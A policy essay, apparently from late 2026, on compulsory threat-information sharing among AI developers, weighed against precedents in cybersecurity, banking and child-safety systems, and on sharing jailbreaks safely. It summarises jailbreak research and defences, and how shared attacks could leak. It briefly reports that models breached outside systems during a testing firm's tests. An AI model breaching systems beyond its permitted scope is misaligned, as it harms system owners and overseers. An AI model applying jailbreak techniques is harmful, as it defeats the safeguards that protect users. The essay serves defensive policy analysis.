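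This exchange started small, and Bloomberg also reported that it remained limited because the companies were unsure what antitrust guidance allowed, according to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*. Chris Meserole's testimony that Forum members had not discussed how to counter distillation fits that account. *The American AI Sector Bands Together To Stop Chinese Theft* (2026), a brief from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, warns that companies could face prosecution for sharing "significant quantities of user data". This warning describes a legal risk and doesn't show that companies have shared such data.

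The US government supports the exchange. In a memorandum of 23 April, the White House promised to tell AI companies what it knows about distillers and their tactics, and to help companies coordinate their defences, according to Digital Policy Alert's *White House Office of Science and Technology Policy issued memorandum* (2026). A day earlier, the House Foreign Affairs Committee had advanced a bill that would create a confidential channel for developers to voluntarily inform the government. Neither the memorandum nor the bill would require developers to inform each other.

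It is hard to tell whether the exchange has reduced distillation. The largest campaigns Anthropic has disclosed ran from May to July, after the companies had started cooperating. But Anthropic may have become better at finding them, perhaps with its competitors' help. Kyle Chan, a researcher at the Brookings Institution, told the Associated Press that finding distillation among legitimate requests is like "looking for needles in an enormous haystack" (Michigan Public, 2026). He thought sharing information between American developers could help.

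Developers also have a stronger commercial reason to cooperate against distillation than against any other kind of misuse. A company that helps its competitors identify a reseller can expect similar help in return, and all of them want to stop cheaper copies of their models. Warning B and C about the saboteur would bring A no such benefit, because A has already closed the account and the people protected would be the town's residents. OpenAI's tip about Kenya shows that companies sometimes help anyway, but the distillation exchange is poor evidence that they will do so reliably when they have nothing to gain.

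### The planned US centre and other channels

In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the Trump administration called for an AI information sharing and analysis centre, or AI-ISAC. Companies use ISACs to warn each other about attacks. Existing ISACs each serve a sector such as banking or energy, and this would be the first for a particular technology. In February 2026 Cybersecurity Dive reported that the centre would probably help AI companies share threat information and brief the government on threats. Nick Andersen, an official at the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), said at the time that a draft memo was going through the government but that there was no timeline.

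The centre doesn't appear to have opened by December 2026. Its prospects may have worsened, because the plan gives a leading role to the Department of Homeland Security, and CISA, which is part of that department, has been absent from public discussion of the White House's newer task force on AI, as Geller (2026) reported in November in *As the White House touts its AI task force*. IT-ISAC, the information technology industry's own centre, argues in *Leverage Existing ISACs to Share AI Threat Information* that existing centres could do the work. They could probably start sooner, though IT-ISAC would gain from that choice.

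The government has moved faster on software flaws. A June 2026 executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, directed the Treasury to form an "AI cybersecurity clearinghouse" with companies that volunteer. In July the administration announced a group of AI developers and essential-service providers to do this work, according to Claims Journal's *US Launching AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House Says* (2026). If two developers' models find the same flaw in a hospital's software, the group can keep the developers from duplicating work and help get the flaw fixed. But its job doesn't include telling OpenAI that someone Anthropic banned for attacking the hospital may now be using ChatGPT.

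Information sharing is even less formal for biological misuse. Hersman (2026), in *Before the Next Mythos Moment*, writes that government and industry have no ready-made channel for it. Much of what the government knows about people seeking biological weapons is also classified. Hersman points to a dispute in June 2026, when the government forced Anthropic to withdraw two models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, over what the company called a narrow jailbreak. The two sides had no shared set of facts and improvised the procedure. Anthropic restored access at the end of the month, after they reached an agreement. Requiring developers to share logs with each other wouldn't fix this, because the government holds much of the missing information.

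Two developments could soon change how developers share threat information. On 12 November the White House task force discussed national standards for how developers report safety incidents and share cybersecurity information, but adopted none, according to EconoTimes' *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting* (2026). The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which protects companies from liability when they exchange certain information about cyberattacks, is due to expire on 11 December. If Congress lets it expire, developers may become more cautious about sharing even simple details such as a phishing address.

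### Who is outside, and what a duty could change

Most AI developers don't belong to the Forum. Non-members include xAI (also called SpaceXAI), the French developer Mistral, and two developers that release open-weight models, Nvidia and the startup Reflection. xAI and Nvidia, along with Microsoft, helped launch the Open Secure AI Alliance in July 2026 (Basenor, *xAI Joins Open Secure AI Alliance*, 2026). But the Alliance concentrates on open security tools, and its proposed exchange of findings isn't meant for tracing banned customers. The Forum said in February that it would try sharing with other leading developers, and in May it was still working on this.

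A duty to share could bring in American companies that refuse such an invitation. That would help because someone banned by all six members could otherwise continue at xAI without any of them having warned the company. But for companies that want to join, an open invitation and clear legal protection may be enough.

Chinese developers are harder to include. A sharing requirement would be hard to enforce against them, and American companies have good reason not to want them in the exchange. If Anthropic had to share its indicators of distillation with Alibaba, Alibaba would learn which accounts Anthropic had found and how to hide the next ones. Developers also can't share logs from open-weight models that other people run privately, even if the law requires it.

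The remaining gap is that a member may know something useful and not share it. It might be embarrassed that a dangerous customer went unnoticed for months, or see no reason to spend staff time protecting a rival's users. A voluntary agreement allows this, so the case for compulsory sharing is strongest here. But nobody outside the Forum knows whether members often withhold information. To find out, a legislature could first require developers to publish how many warnings they send, how many requests for information they refuse and how quickly they act on what they receive, which they could do without sharing any conversations.

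## What threat sharing achieved in cybersecurity, banking and child protection

The Frontier Model Forum has published too little for outsiders to judge its exchange, but companies in other industries have warned competitors about abuse for years. Auditors and researchers have measured some of the results. The table lists the main American systems and an international terrorism database.

| System | What companies send | Recipient | Compulsory? | Legal protection |
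|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 | Technical indicators and defences | Other companies and the government | No | Protection from lawsuits, including antitrust suits |
| Section 314(b) of the USA PATRIOT Act | Information about suspicious customers and transactions | Other registered financial institutions | No | Protection from civil liability |
| Suspicious-activity reports | Details of suspicious customers and transactions | Government | Yes | Protection from civil liability |
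| Child abuse reports | Images and account details | A national clearing house | Yes | Limited protection from lawsuits |
| Lantern | Account details, web addresses, image fingerprints | Other members | No | Mainly the members' own agreement |
| Terrorism hash database | Fingerprints of images, videos and documents | Other members | No | Mainly the members' own agreement |

The compulsory reports all go to a central body, while sharing between competitors is voluntary. The same is true in cybersecurity, where a 2022 law requires some companies to report attacks to the government. The Congressional Research Service's *The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015* (2026) mentions that Congress could consider requiring security companies, cloud providers or banks to share information. Requiring AI developers to share with each other would therefore go further than any system in the table.

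### What the 2015 Act protects

The 2015 Act lets companies give each other "cyber threat indicators", such as the address of a server that controls malware. The U.S. Code's *Authorizations for preventing, detecting, analyzing, and mitigating cybersecurity threats* permits this "notwithstanding any other provision of law", so privacy statutes don't prevent it. The Schiff–Banks bill on AI security lifts only antitrust liability and would give AI developers much less protection.

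Before sharing an indicator, a company must remove any information that it knows to be personal and that isn't directly related to the threat. It can check the indicator itself or run software that removes the information. In the invented log about unpaid bills, a company that had confirmed phishing could share the payment link and the sender's address, but would have to remove the names and debts of the 340 customers.

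The U.S. Code's *Protection from liability* requires courts to dismiss lawsuits over sharing that follows the Act. The antitrust exemption covers exchanges that help prevent, investigate or limit a cyberattack, but doesn't permit price-fixing or swapping customer lists. Governments generally can't use an indicator they receive under the Act to regulate the lawful activities of the company that sent it. This restriction addresses one of the Frontier Model Forum's worries, that telling others about a problem will lead to a penalty.

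The Act also creates no duty to act on a warning. A legislature that required sharing between AI developers would have to decide whether to impose one. If developer A warns B about the water-pump saboteur and B does nothing, the town might sue B. Making B liable would encourage it to take warnings seriously, but B might also respond by closing every account that A mentions.

The privacy rule seems to have worked. *Cybersecurity* (2025), by Congress's audit office, the GAO, reports that federal agencies removed personal information before sharing indicators. In the government's automated programme, software looks for personal details and sends possible cases to a human reviewer. However, much of the evidence comes from officials describing their own work. Indicators are also short and usually have a fixed format, so checking them for personal details is much easier than finding every such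 detail in a long conversation.

### What happened when the protection lapsed

Congress set the Act to expire after ten years, and it lapsed on 30 September 2025, during a government shutdown. Congress renewed it on 12 November, but only until 30 January 2026, and it then lapsed again for several days (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Congress Extends CISA 2015 Through September 2026*, 2026). The next renewal, signed on 3 February, applied retroactively from the original expiry (*Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September*, 2026). A further stopgap moved the expiry to 11 December (DiMolfetta, *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law*, 2026).

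Thirty-five business groups have asked for a ten-year renewal of the Act, according to Starks (2026) in *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law*. The House's version of the defence bill includes this renewal, but the Senate's doesn't. Senator Rand Paul has blocked a long renewal because he also wants Congress to stop the government from pressing social media companies to restrict speech. On 8 December, House lawmakers introduced a spending bill that would extend the Act again, according to Matishak (2026) in *Major cyber info-sharing law would get a brief reprieve*.

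The Act's lapses provide a rough test of how much legal protection matters. Michael Daniel, who leads the Cyber Threat Alliance, through which security companies exchange information, told Roll Call (*Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate*, 2026) that he hadn't seen "too much change" in sharing. He thought the uncertainty might have discouraged organisations from starting or expanding it. This is one person's impression, and companies may have kept sharing because they expected Congress to renew the Act. But if Daniel is right, protection matters most when companies are starting to share, as AI developers are now. He also thinks the Act's definitions could already cover much of what AI companies need, though he wants Congress to add distillation.

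### Counting indicators

Under the Act, CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, runs a free service called Automated Indicator Sharing, which passes indicators between participants' computers in real time. DHS OIG's *CISA Has Not Finalized Plans for Automated Cyber Threat Information Sharing* (2025), by the inspector general of CISA's parent department, gives these figures.

| Year | Indicators and defensive measures shared | Participants |
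|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 1.7 million | 188 |
| 2018 | 4.4 million | 252 |
| 2019 | 4.6 million | 268 |
| 2020 | 12.0 million | 304 |
| 2021 | 9.9 million | 150 |
| 2022 | 0.8 million | 135 |
| 2023 | 1.1 million | 88 |
| 2024 | 10.3 million | 105 |

The number of items shared fell sharply in 2022 because one federal participant, which had supplied about 9 million, stopped sharing. It recovered in 2024 mainly because one private cybersecurity platform joined. That company supplied 89% of the collection open to all participants and 83% of the collection for federal agencies. Each share is about 4.4 million items, so CISA probably counted most of them twice. Without that company, the 2024 total would have been about 1.5 million.

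The number of participants fell by 65% from its peak, which the inspector general blames partly on too little recruitment. The service costs about $1 million a month. Only 10 of the 135 participants the auditors approached gave feedback. All ten were private organisations, and those interviewed found the service useful, but such a small, self-selected group is weak evidence.

Participants told CISA that they had less trouble with the volume of indicators than with finding the ones relevant to their own industry. Some avoided uncategorised lists. CISA now scores each indicator to help recipients filter out false alarms, after DHS OIG (2022) found limited progress on quality. If a law made AI developers publish how many warnings they send, one company could double the industry's total by forwarding every automated flag. The number of warnings that led a recipient to confirm misuse would be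 more informative.

### How little threat feeds overlap

Security teams often receive indicators as feeds, which are regularly updated lists. *A different cup of TI?* (Bouwman, Griffioen and colleagues, 2020) compared feeds from two leading vendors, for which customers paid roughly $100,000 to $650,000 a year. Both vendors claimed to track the same 22 groups of attackers, but on average only 2.5% to 4.0% of the indicators for those groups appeared in both feeds. The overlap was this small even though the researchers treated each indicator as valid for 360 days, which made matches easier to find. When an indicator appeared in both feeds, one vendor listed it about a month after the other on average.

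Such low overlap suggests that companies see different parts of the same threat and could learn a lot from each other. It may also mean that together they still miss most attacks, which researchers can't easily check because nobody has a complete list of attacks to compare the feeds with. If companies had acted only on indicators that two of them agreed on, they would have discarded more than 95% of these.

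One exchange ran into this problem because it checked its information too strictly. In 2020 more than 4,000 volunteers joined the COVID-19 Cyber Threat Coalition to collect web domains that criminals used during the pandemic. The coalition checked submissions with VirusTotal, a service that combines the results of many security scanners. *Helping hands* (Bouwman, Le Pochat and colleagues, 2022) found that this kept false alarms low but excluded many of the volunteers' own finds. The blocklist consisted largely of ordinary phishing domains, and only 1.4% to 3.6% of it concerned COVID-19. Existing security services already covered 58.4% of the whole list but only 25.1% of the pandemic-related domains. The volunteers therefore added most on pandemic-related domains, but a check based on existing scanners is also most likely to reject good finds there, because the scanners cover fewer of them.

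Shared data can also be wrong, hard to use or late. *Sharing cyber threat intelligence* (Jin, Kim and colleagues, 2024) examined about 6 million items from ten public sources and found incorrect information in 19% of the entries describing attackers. That figure includes information entered in the wrong form, so it isn't a rate of false accusations. Only 0.09% of indicators came with a rule that software could use to detect an attack, and more than half contained descriptions that someone would have to read. About 72% of web addresses appeared in the sources no later than the day they reached VirusTotal, but malware fingerprints took much longer to appear.

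The best evidence that sharing works comes from an experiment by Galloway, Chang and colleagues (2026), *Actively Understanding the Dynamics and Risks of the Threat Intelligence Ecosystem*. They submitted programs containing marked network addresses to security vendors and tracked where the addresses went. When vendors passed the information on, somebody almost always disrupted the threat. But some vendors shared only part of what they found, and slow vendors delayed the others by hours or days. These results support requiring AI developers to share by a deadline more directly than anything the AI industry has published, though it is much easier to judge whether a network address is malicious than whether a customer is.

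### Banks and their suspicious customers

Banks are a closer comparison because they share information about people. McDermott's *FinCEN clarifies the scope of Section 314(b) information sharing includes fraud* (2026) explains that Section 314(b) lets registered financial institutions tell each other about individuals and organisations they suspect of money laundering or financing terrorism. FinCEN is the Treasury's financial crimes unit. For example, a bank might learn that money its customer sends to a second bank moves straight on to a third. The information must stay confidential, but the recipient can use it to decide whether to keep a customer.

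In June 2026 FinCEN confirmed that sharing under section 314(b) can cover fraud. Banks can also share in real time, according to *Banks can share fraud data in real time, Fincen says* (Pape, 2026), though the Bank Policy Institute, an industry lobby, wants Congress to write legal protection for this sharing into law. *FinCEN 314(b) Information Sharing* (Berkovic) reports that FinCEN also dropped a requirement that the information concern a specific customer of the recipient. This makes it easier to warn a bank before a fraudster arrives, as one AI developer would want to warn another.

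Berkovic puts participation in section 314(b) information sharing at roughly 6,100 institutions, out of more than 324,000 that file financial-crime reports. The figures come from a vendor's blog, and many of those filers probably have little to share. Even so, the law has protected sharing since 2001, and many institutions still don't take part. This is some evidence against the view that AI developers need only legal permission to share logs.

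Financial institutions must file suspicious-activity reports with FinCEN, which received about 4.6 million in the 2023 fiscal year. Banks can face enormous fines for missing a money launderer but rarely face any penalty for reporting an innocent customer. In the economist Előd Takáts's 2011 model of "crying wolf", higher fines for missed cases lead banks to report more transactions that they barely suspect, which makes it harder for investigators to pick out the serious ones.

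A survey of 19 banks that the Bank Policy Institute published in 2018 fits this model. The banks reviewed about 16 million alerts in a year and filed more than 640,000 reports. At the median bank, law enforcement followed up on about 4% of reports. The institute has an interest in lighter reporting rules, and a report that gets no immediate follow-up can be useful years later when an investigator searches for a name. Still, the survey suggests that banks file many reports mainly to protect themselves.

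AI developers would face the same incentive if a law punished them only for failing to share. Developer A's safest choice would be to forward all its automated flags, though nearly all would concern innocent people. Limiting the duty to confirmed bans would reduce this problem, but only if regulators also checked for bans A had wrongly confirmed.

Over-reporting hurts customers as well as investigators. In 2023 Ron Lieber and Tara Siegel Bernard reported in The New York Times that American banks were closing the accounts of people who had apparently done nothing wrong, often without giving a reason. Some could no longer pay their rent or staff. Banks cannot reveal that a suspicious-activity report exists, which makes a mistake very hard to contest. Law360's *Banks Can Discuss Fraud Without Disclosing SARs* reports that in September 2026 regulators said banks may discuss the suspected fraud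 with the customer if they don't disclose the report. This helps a little, but customers still can't correct a report they don't know about.

Singapore has moved closest to compulsory sharing between competitors. In April 2024 its central bank launched COSMIC, a platform where six large banks can share information about customers who show several warning signs of financial crime. Sharing was voluntary at first, but the central bank planned to make it compulsory. Starting with only a few banks, serious risks and customers who pass a set threshold seems sensible, and an AI law could copy this approach.

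### Fingerprints of abuse images

Platforms find known child abuse images by comparing hashes, which are codes computed from images. After a trained reviewer confirms that an image is illegal, software such as Microsoft's PhotoDNA computes a hash that usually still matches if someone resizes or compresses the image. A platform that receives the hash can find copies without storing the image. OpenAI and Anthropic already check uploaded images this way, so a new sharing duty would add little to the detection of known images.

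American law requires platforms to report apparent child abuse material to a clearing house run by the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, which received about 20.5 million reports in 2024. That year, the Stanford Internet Observatory found that police struggled to tell which reports were urgent, partly because platforms often left out important details. Compulsory reporting therefore produced low-quality reports here, as in banking, even though abuse images are much easier to judge than bank transfers.

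The law doesn't require platforms to search for such images. If it did, courts might treat a platform as an agent of the government, and defendants could argue that it had searched their files without a warrant. A duty to search AI conversations for criminals could raise the same problem. The risk is probably lower if a developer only has to share what it found in searches it chose to run.

Companies can't use fingerprints to identify people who groom children in conversation, because there may be no known image to match. The Tech Coalition, an industry group, started Lantern in 2023 to help companies find them. Members share "signals" such as email addresses, usernames, web addresses and the keywords that groomers use. A signal isn't proof of abuse, and each company must investigate under its own rules before it acts. In the pilot, the file-storage service MEGA shared web addresses that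 led Meta to remove more than 10,000 Facebook and Instagram profiles, pages and accounts.

Lantern's members had contributed about 768,000 signals by the end of 2023 and added about 296,000 in 2024, according to the Tech Coalition. They acted on about 31,000 accounts in 2023 and 102,000 in 2024. The increase is encouraging, particularly because members added fewer new signals in 2024. But the companies count their own results, and the figures don't show how many of the accounts belonged to innocent people or would have been closed without Lantern.

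Lantern is the closest existing model for telling B about A's ban on the saboteur. It gives another company enough information to find the account, and that company then relies on its own records. It works without a legal duty to share, probably because hardly any company wants a reputation for sheltering child abusers. Developers have weaker reasons to help each other against dating fraud or political spam.

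### The terrorism database and its critics

In 2016, Facebook, Microsoft, Twitter and YouTube announced a shared database of digital fingerprints of terrorist images and videos. The Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism, an industry body, now runs it. Members choose which fingerprints to add, and each decides under its own rules what to do about a match.

A fingerprint is less reliable evidence here because the legality of a terrorist video depends on its use. A militant posts a video of an execution to attract recruits, a journalist shows part of it in a report, and a lawyer saves it to prove a war crime. All three copies can match the same fingerprint. Human Rights Watch warned in 2020 that platforms were removing videos that investigators needed as evidence. Outsiders couldn't tell how often the shared database led to these removals because they couldn't inspect its contents.

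The same year, the legal scholar Evelyn Douek argued more broadly in *The Rise of Content Cartels* that when platforms pool their decisions, one company's mistake can spread to the others, and the affected user may never learn where it began. Members can review each match, but a small platform with few moderators may delete whatever the database flags. The choice of entries is also political. The database focused for years on groups listed by the United Nations, most of them Islamist, before the Forum announced in 2021 that it would add material such as attackers' manifestos.

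An exchange between AI developers could make the same mistakes with greater consequences, because it might cut people off from a tool they need for work. If one developer wrongly banned a virologist, she could lose access to other developers' models as well. To prevent this, a law could require each company to make its own decision, record which warning prompted it, and let an independent auditor check a sample of these decisions.

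### Whether a conversation can become an indicator

The cybersecurity and hash systems mostly share small items that have the same meaning wherever they appear. Banks share more about individuals, but section 314(b) doesn't let them copy full customer records to competitors. AI developers could likewise share some parts of an interaction log.

| Item in a developer's log | Useful as an indicator? | Reason |
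|---|---|---|
| Phishing link | Yes | The address leads to the same place whoever sends it |
| Known malware file | Yes | Copies match until someone alters the file |
| Distillation prompt sent thousands of times | Usually | Software can look for the repeated template |
| Saboteur's email address | Yes, for a time | It links accounts until the saboteur changes it |
| Jailbreak copied from a website | Usually | Large parts of the wording stay the same |
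| Saboteur's request for a pump-controller program | No | Engineers ask for the same thing |

Differences in wording are the easier problem. Ordinary hashes miss reworded prompts, but software can turn a text into a list of numbers that stays similar when the wording changes. Developer B could then search for requests close to one that developer A had found. Someone must decide how close a match has to be, because a strict setting misses requests that users have rewritten or translated, while a loose one catches people who merely asked about the same subject. The numbers can also reveal much of the original text, so sharing them isn't anonymous.

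Better matching doesn't show what a user intends. A fingerprint broad enough to find the saboteur's reworded request for a pump-controller program would also match most engineers' requests for one, because the requests are alike.

A case at Google shows that intent can be hard to judge even from a picture. In 2022 Kashmir Hill reported in The New York Times on a father who had photographed his toddler's swollen groin at a nurse's request. Google's software flagged the photograph as child abuse. Because the photograph was new, the software had to classify its content instead of matching it to a known image. Police cleared the father, but Google still refused to restore his account. Conversations about viruses, weapons or software flaws will often need the same kind of judgement about intent, which can't be made by matching fingerprints of the text.

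Developer A can tell developer B the reason for a ban, but B then has to trust A's reading of a conversation B hasn't seen. If the account's owner disputes the ban, B may need to ask A for the passages that support it, so A would have to keep those passages for as long as an appeal is possible.

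## Sharing jailbreaks and red-team data without spreading them

A jailbreak is easier to share than most of what an interaction log contains, because a developer can defend against it without knowing who wrote it or why. Members of the Frontier Model Forum already keep shared repositories of jailbreaks. But anyone who obtains a working jailbreak can use it, possibly against several companies' models, so a law that made developers share jailbreaks could help attackers if recipients were careless. This risk is easier to control if developers need only a few examples to build a defence.

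### How much a defence learns from a few attacks

Many developers protect a model with a classifier, a smaller model that screens requests or answers and blocks harmful ones. In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) tested how quickly a classifier could learn to stop new attacks. They used six jailbreak strategies against GPT-4o and two small open-weight models, and showed the classifier one successful example of each strategy. A language model then wrote variations on the examples, and the researchers trained the classifier on these and on harmless prompts. About 1.3% of attacks succeeded with the variations, compared with 12% without them.

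The experiment assumed that the company would discover a jailbreak after somebody had used it. Sharing could help developers learn of jailbreaks, since developer B can't train on an attack that only developer A has noticed. But sharing would come too late if a single answer were enough to cause serious harm.

Developers can also train a classifier before they see any real attacks. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) used written rules describing permitted and forbidden content about chemical weapons, and a model generated examples of both. The training data also included machine-written attacks based on known jailbreak techniques. Red-teamers later found two general ways around this kind of classifier. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) addressed both by using one classifier to check each answer together with the request that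 produced it. Another developer could have made the same change after reading a short description of the two weaknesses, without seeing any of the attacks.

*Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a small classifier that learns from real traffic. Sangfor, a Chinese security company, sells it to screen requests to customers' AI models. When a new kind of attack gets past the classifier, staff collect at least 30 examples, and language models turn them into about 4,000 training examples, half of them harmless. The updated classifier is ready in 16 to 24 hours.

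| Study | Trained on | Result against attacks | Effect on harmless requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peng and colleagues | One real example per strategy, plus variations | Success down 99.6%, or 93.6% for altered strategies | Slightly more refusals |
| Sharma and colleagues | Machine-written examples | Over 95% refused, up from 14% | Refusals up 0.38 percentage points |
| Cunningham and colleagues | Machine-written examples | One serious flaw in about 198,000 attempts | 0.05% of all requests refused |
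| Ming and colleagues, role-play jailbreaks | About 30 real examples, plus variations | 98% detected, up from 97% | 2% wrongly blocked, down from 67% |
| Ming and colleagues, help with gambling | About 30 real examples, plus variations | 99% detected, up from 43% | 1.5% wrongly blocked, down from 18% |

Each team used its own attacks, so the rows don't show which method is best. Employees of the companies that use these defences also took part in all four studies. Still, all four indicate that a few examples can be enough. The results also show why a law should count false refusals. A rise of 0.38 percentage points means 3,800 more refusals per million requests, and the role-play row shows how often a classifier can misclassify harmless requests that look like an attack.

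Published attacks are useful too. *GuardrailAgent* (Chang, Chu and colleagues, 2026) used public datasets and papers to build a defence that caught 93.1% of attacks from more than ten jailbreak methods before the model answered. But attackers change their methods when a defence blocks them. *Self-Evolving Defense* (2026) tested two fixed defences, and both became less effective once attackers could revise their prompts after each failure. A large archive of old jailbreaks is probably less useful to B than a quick warning about a new one.

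### What users' logs add

Sangfor's experience is the best evidence on what real traffic reveals. Between April and June 2026, 15 new threats got past its classifier, and the automated system closed the gap for all but one, an attack in a language that the models writing its training examples handled poorly. Some threats were new jailbreak techniques, which staff also learned about from their own red-teaming, research papers and security forums. Others were harmful subjects that nobody had trained the classifier to recognise. Staff learned of these mainly from customers, such as a bank that noticed requests for help with gambling.

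Attacks that involve unfamiliar subjects are hard to find without real traffic because the requests look ordinary. *AdaptiveGuard* (2025) describes a classifier that retrains itself when a prompt looks unlike its training data. In Ming and colleagues' tests, it did well on new jailbreak techniques but poorly on a new kind of territorial misinformation. On a measure that counts both missed attacks and false alarms, it scored only 19 out of 100 on that misinformation, while Sangfor's updated classifier scored 99.

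This evidence favours having developers read their own traffic more than having them exchange it. Once A has confirmed a new threat, it can send B a description and a few dozen examples, which A's staff can rewrite to contain no customer's words. B can then generate thousands of training examples itself, as Sangfor does.

Logs also show what harmless users ask, which helps developers avoid false refusals. Sharma and colleagues used harmless examples from contractors instead of customers, and Cunningham and colleagues suggest that data closer to real traffic could produce better classifiers. A large developer already has plenty of such traffic. A startup without it can begin with public collections such as WildChat, which contains prompts that people sent to ChatGPT.

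Paid red-teaming is a better source of the most dangerous jailbreaks than customer logs, because most customers never look for them. Anthropic invited 405 people to attack its first classifiers and offered up to $15,000 for a jailbreak that worked on nearly all of ten questions about weapons of mass destruction. The records are full of dangerous material, but they don't expose anybody's private conversations. A rule requiring developers to share jailbreaks should start with these records and include customers' attacks only after a developer has confirmed and rewritten them.

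### How often a jailbreak works on another model

A's jailbreak is most useful to B if it also works on B's model. The survey *SoK* (2026) compared many attacks across models and found that the most transferable one succeeded about 43% of the time on average. Transfer to well-protected commercial models can be weaker. In *JailBound* (2026), attacks developed on a small open-weight model from Alibaba worked on Claude Sonnet 4.5 in about 21% of cases, which is still far too often if an attacker can try hundreds of times.

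Similar models tend to share weaknesses. *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations* (2025) compared 380 pairs of open-weight models and found that attacks did not transfer poorly between any of the very similar pairs. A startup that builds on another company's open-weight model would therefore have good reason to want warnings about that model.

Small differences in training can still change which attack works best. Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, trained 150 small models, many of which differed only in random choices made during training. When they repeated all of the training on the same data, the most effective of 91 attack templates stayed the same in only 27% of pairs of models, compared with 67% when they repeated only the final stage. Yet the prompts that worked best on one model were only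 about 7% less successful on another trained on the same data. B should test A's jailbreaks itself, because their ranking may differ on its model even though many of the same attacks work.

A jailbreak that transfers between models is more useful to share and more harmful to leak. If it works on both A's and B's models, a warning lets B fix a weakness it may have missed, but a leak exposes both companies. If it works only on A's model, B gains little from seeing it, while A bears all the risk. So it makes sense to find out which models are vulnerable before sending the attack to everyone. Transfer can also help a developer detect jailbreaks without exchanging any data. *Exploring and Developing a Pre-Model Safeguard with Draft Models* (2026) tests whether a developer can spot a jailbreak by first trying the prompt on a small model and checking whether the answer is unsafe.

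### How shared attacks could leak

Sharing jailbreaks and red-team data gives more people access to them, and an intruder could get in through any of those people's accounts. In 2015 Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, disclosed that an intruder had entered its confidential list of software flaws through the account of someone who had reused a password. The intruder had read about 185 private entries, 53 of them about severe flaws, and Mozilla believed the intruder had used one to attack Firefox users. If each company had a 5% chance of leaking in a year, independently of the others, the chance of at least one leak would be about 26% with six companies and 46% with twelve.

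A common store would also attract intelligence agencies and criminals. The US National Security Agency kept a secret tool for attacking Windows, which a group called the Shadow Brokers obtained and published in April 2017. Microsoft had released a fix in March, but in May the WannaCry ransomware used the tool to infect more than 200,000 computers, largely because their owners hadn't installed the fix.

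AI developers can avoid much of that delay because they can update a model on their own servers for every user at once. But the developer of an open-weight model can't update the copies people have already downloaded, so a leaked jailbreak may keep working for as long as anyone runs those copies.

Recipients can leak deliberately as well. Microsoft gives security companies early details of flaws in its software so that they can protect their customers. In 2012 it expelled a Chinese company, Hangzhou DPTech, from this program for breaking its confidentiality agreement after attack code based on the shared details appeared online. In 2025, after suspicions of another leak, Microsoft stopped sending sample attack code to some Chinese companies and gave them written descriptions instead. AI developers could start with written descriptions rather than wait for a leak.

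Finally, a competitor could use a jailbreak to damage the company whose model it breaks. The dispute over Anthropic's Fable 5 in June 2026 shows how much damage is possible. Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and develops its own models, got Fable 5 to find software flaws and, in one case, write code that exploited one. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, took the finding to the Treasury Secretary, according to Tech Times' *Amazon Triggered Claude Fable 5 Shutdown* (2026), citing The Wall Street Journal. The government then barred foreign nationals from using the model. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality, so it suspended access for everyone.

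In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic said that the government's letter gave no details of the problem and that other public models could find the same flaws without a jailbreak. Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing down the danger. Poireault (2026) reported in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* that Anthropic's new classifier blocked the technique in over 99% of cases but also flagged more harmless coding requests. These accounts don't show that Amazon acted for commercial reasons, but another company might, and a duty to share would give it many more opportunities to do so.

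### What software flaws suggest about secrecy and deadlines

Security researchers usually handle a software flaw by telling the maker privately and agreeing to an embargo, which keeps the flaw secret while the maker fixes it. How long secrecy is useful depends partly on how soon someone else will find the same flaw. *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers* (Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre, 2024) argues that foreign adversaries will find AI flaws even if researchers don't look for them. Studies of software support this only partly. In 2017, Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of RAND estimated that after a year, outsiders had found and disclosed about 5.7% of a collection of secret flaws. The same year, Trey Herr, Bruce Schneier and Christopher Morris put the yearly rate of independent rediscovery at 15% to 20% in a different set of flaws.

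Most software flaws in these studies therefore stayed secret for at least a year, as far as anyone could tell. Jailbreaks probably don't stay secret as long, because anyone with an account can try new wording and many people do. I know of no study that has measured this for jailbreaks, so a legislature should not assume that they will stay secret.

Deadlines seem to encourage faster fixes. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, normally gives makers 90 days to fix a flaw before publishing it. It reported that makers took 52 days on average in 2021, down from about 80 days three years earlier. Other pressures may also have contributed.

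Embargoes become harder to keep as more companies join them. Several teams independently discovered Meltdown and Spectre, two flaws in computer processors, and the industry kept them secret for about seven months while it prepared fixes. The news came out in January 2018, almost a week before the agreed date, after outsiders noticed unusual changes to the public code of the Linux operating system.

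Without a common date, companies may also disclose the same problem at very different times. In late July 2026 the testing company Irregular told Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta that their models had breached outside systems during its tests. *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the companies disclosed this separately, with Google last. The case concerned AI agents, not jailbreaks, but companies could also disclose a shared jailbreak at different times, and the first to publish might reveal a weakness that the others hadn't fixed.

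Ninety days would be too long for most jailbreaks. Sangfor updates its small classifier within a day, and Anthropic had a new safeguard for Fable 5 in less than three weeks. Two weeks would be a reasonable starting point for a serious jailbreak of a hosted model, with extensions if the developer can show that a quicker fix would block many harmless requests.

### A handling procedure

Suppose A's red team finds a jailbreak that makes A's model give detailed help with a toxin, and the same jailbreak works on B's model. A clearing house could handle it as follows.

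1. A tells B the same day, before it tells other competitors. It sends the full text over an encrypted channel to a few named engineers. If people are in immediate danger, A also tells the government.
2. The clearing house checks that the attack is real and tests it on the other members' models, with their permission. If C's model fails, C gets the text too. If D's model resists, D gets only the result.
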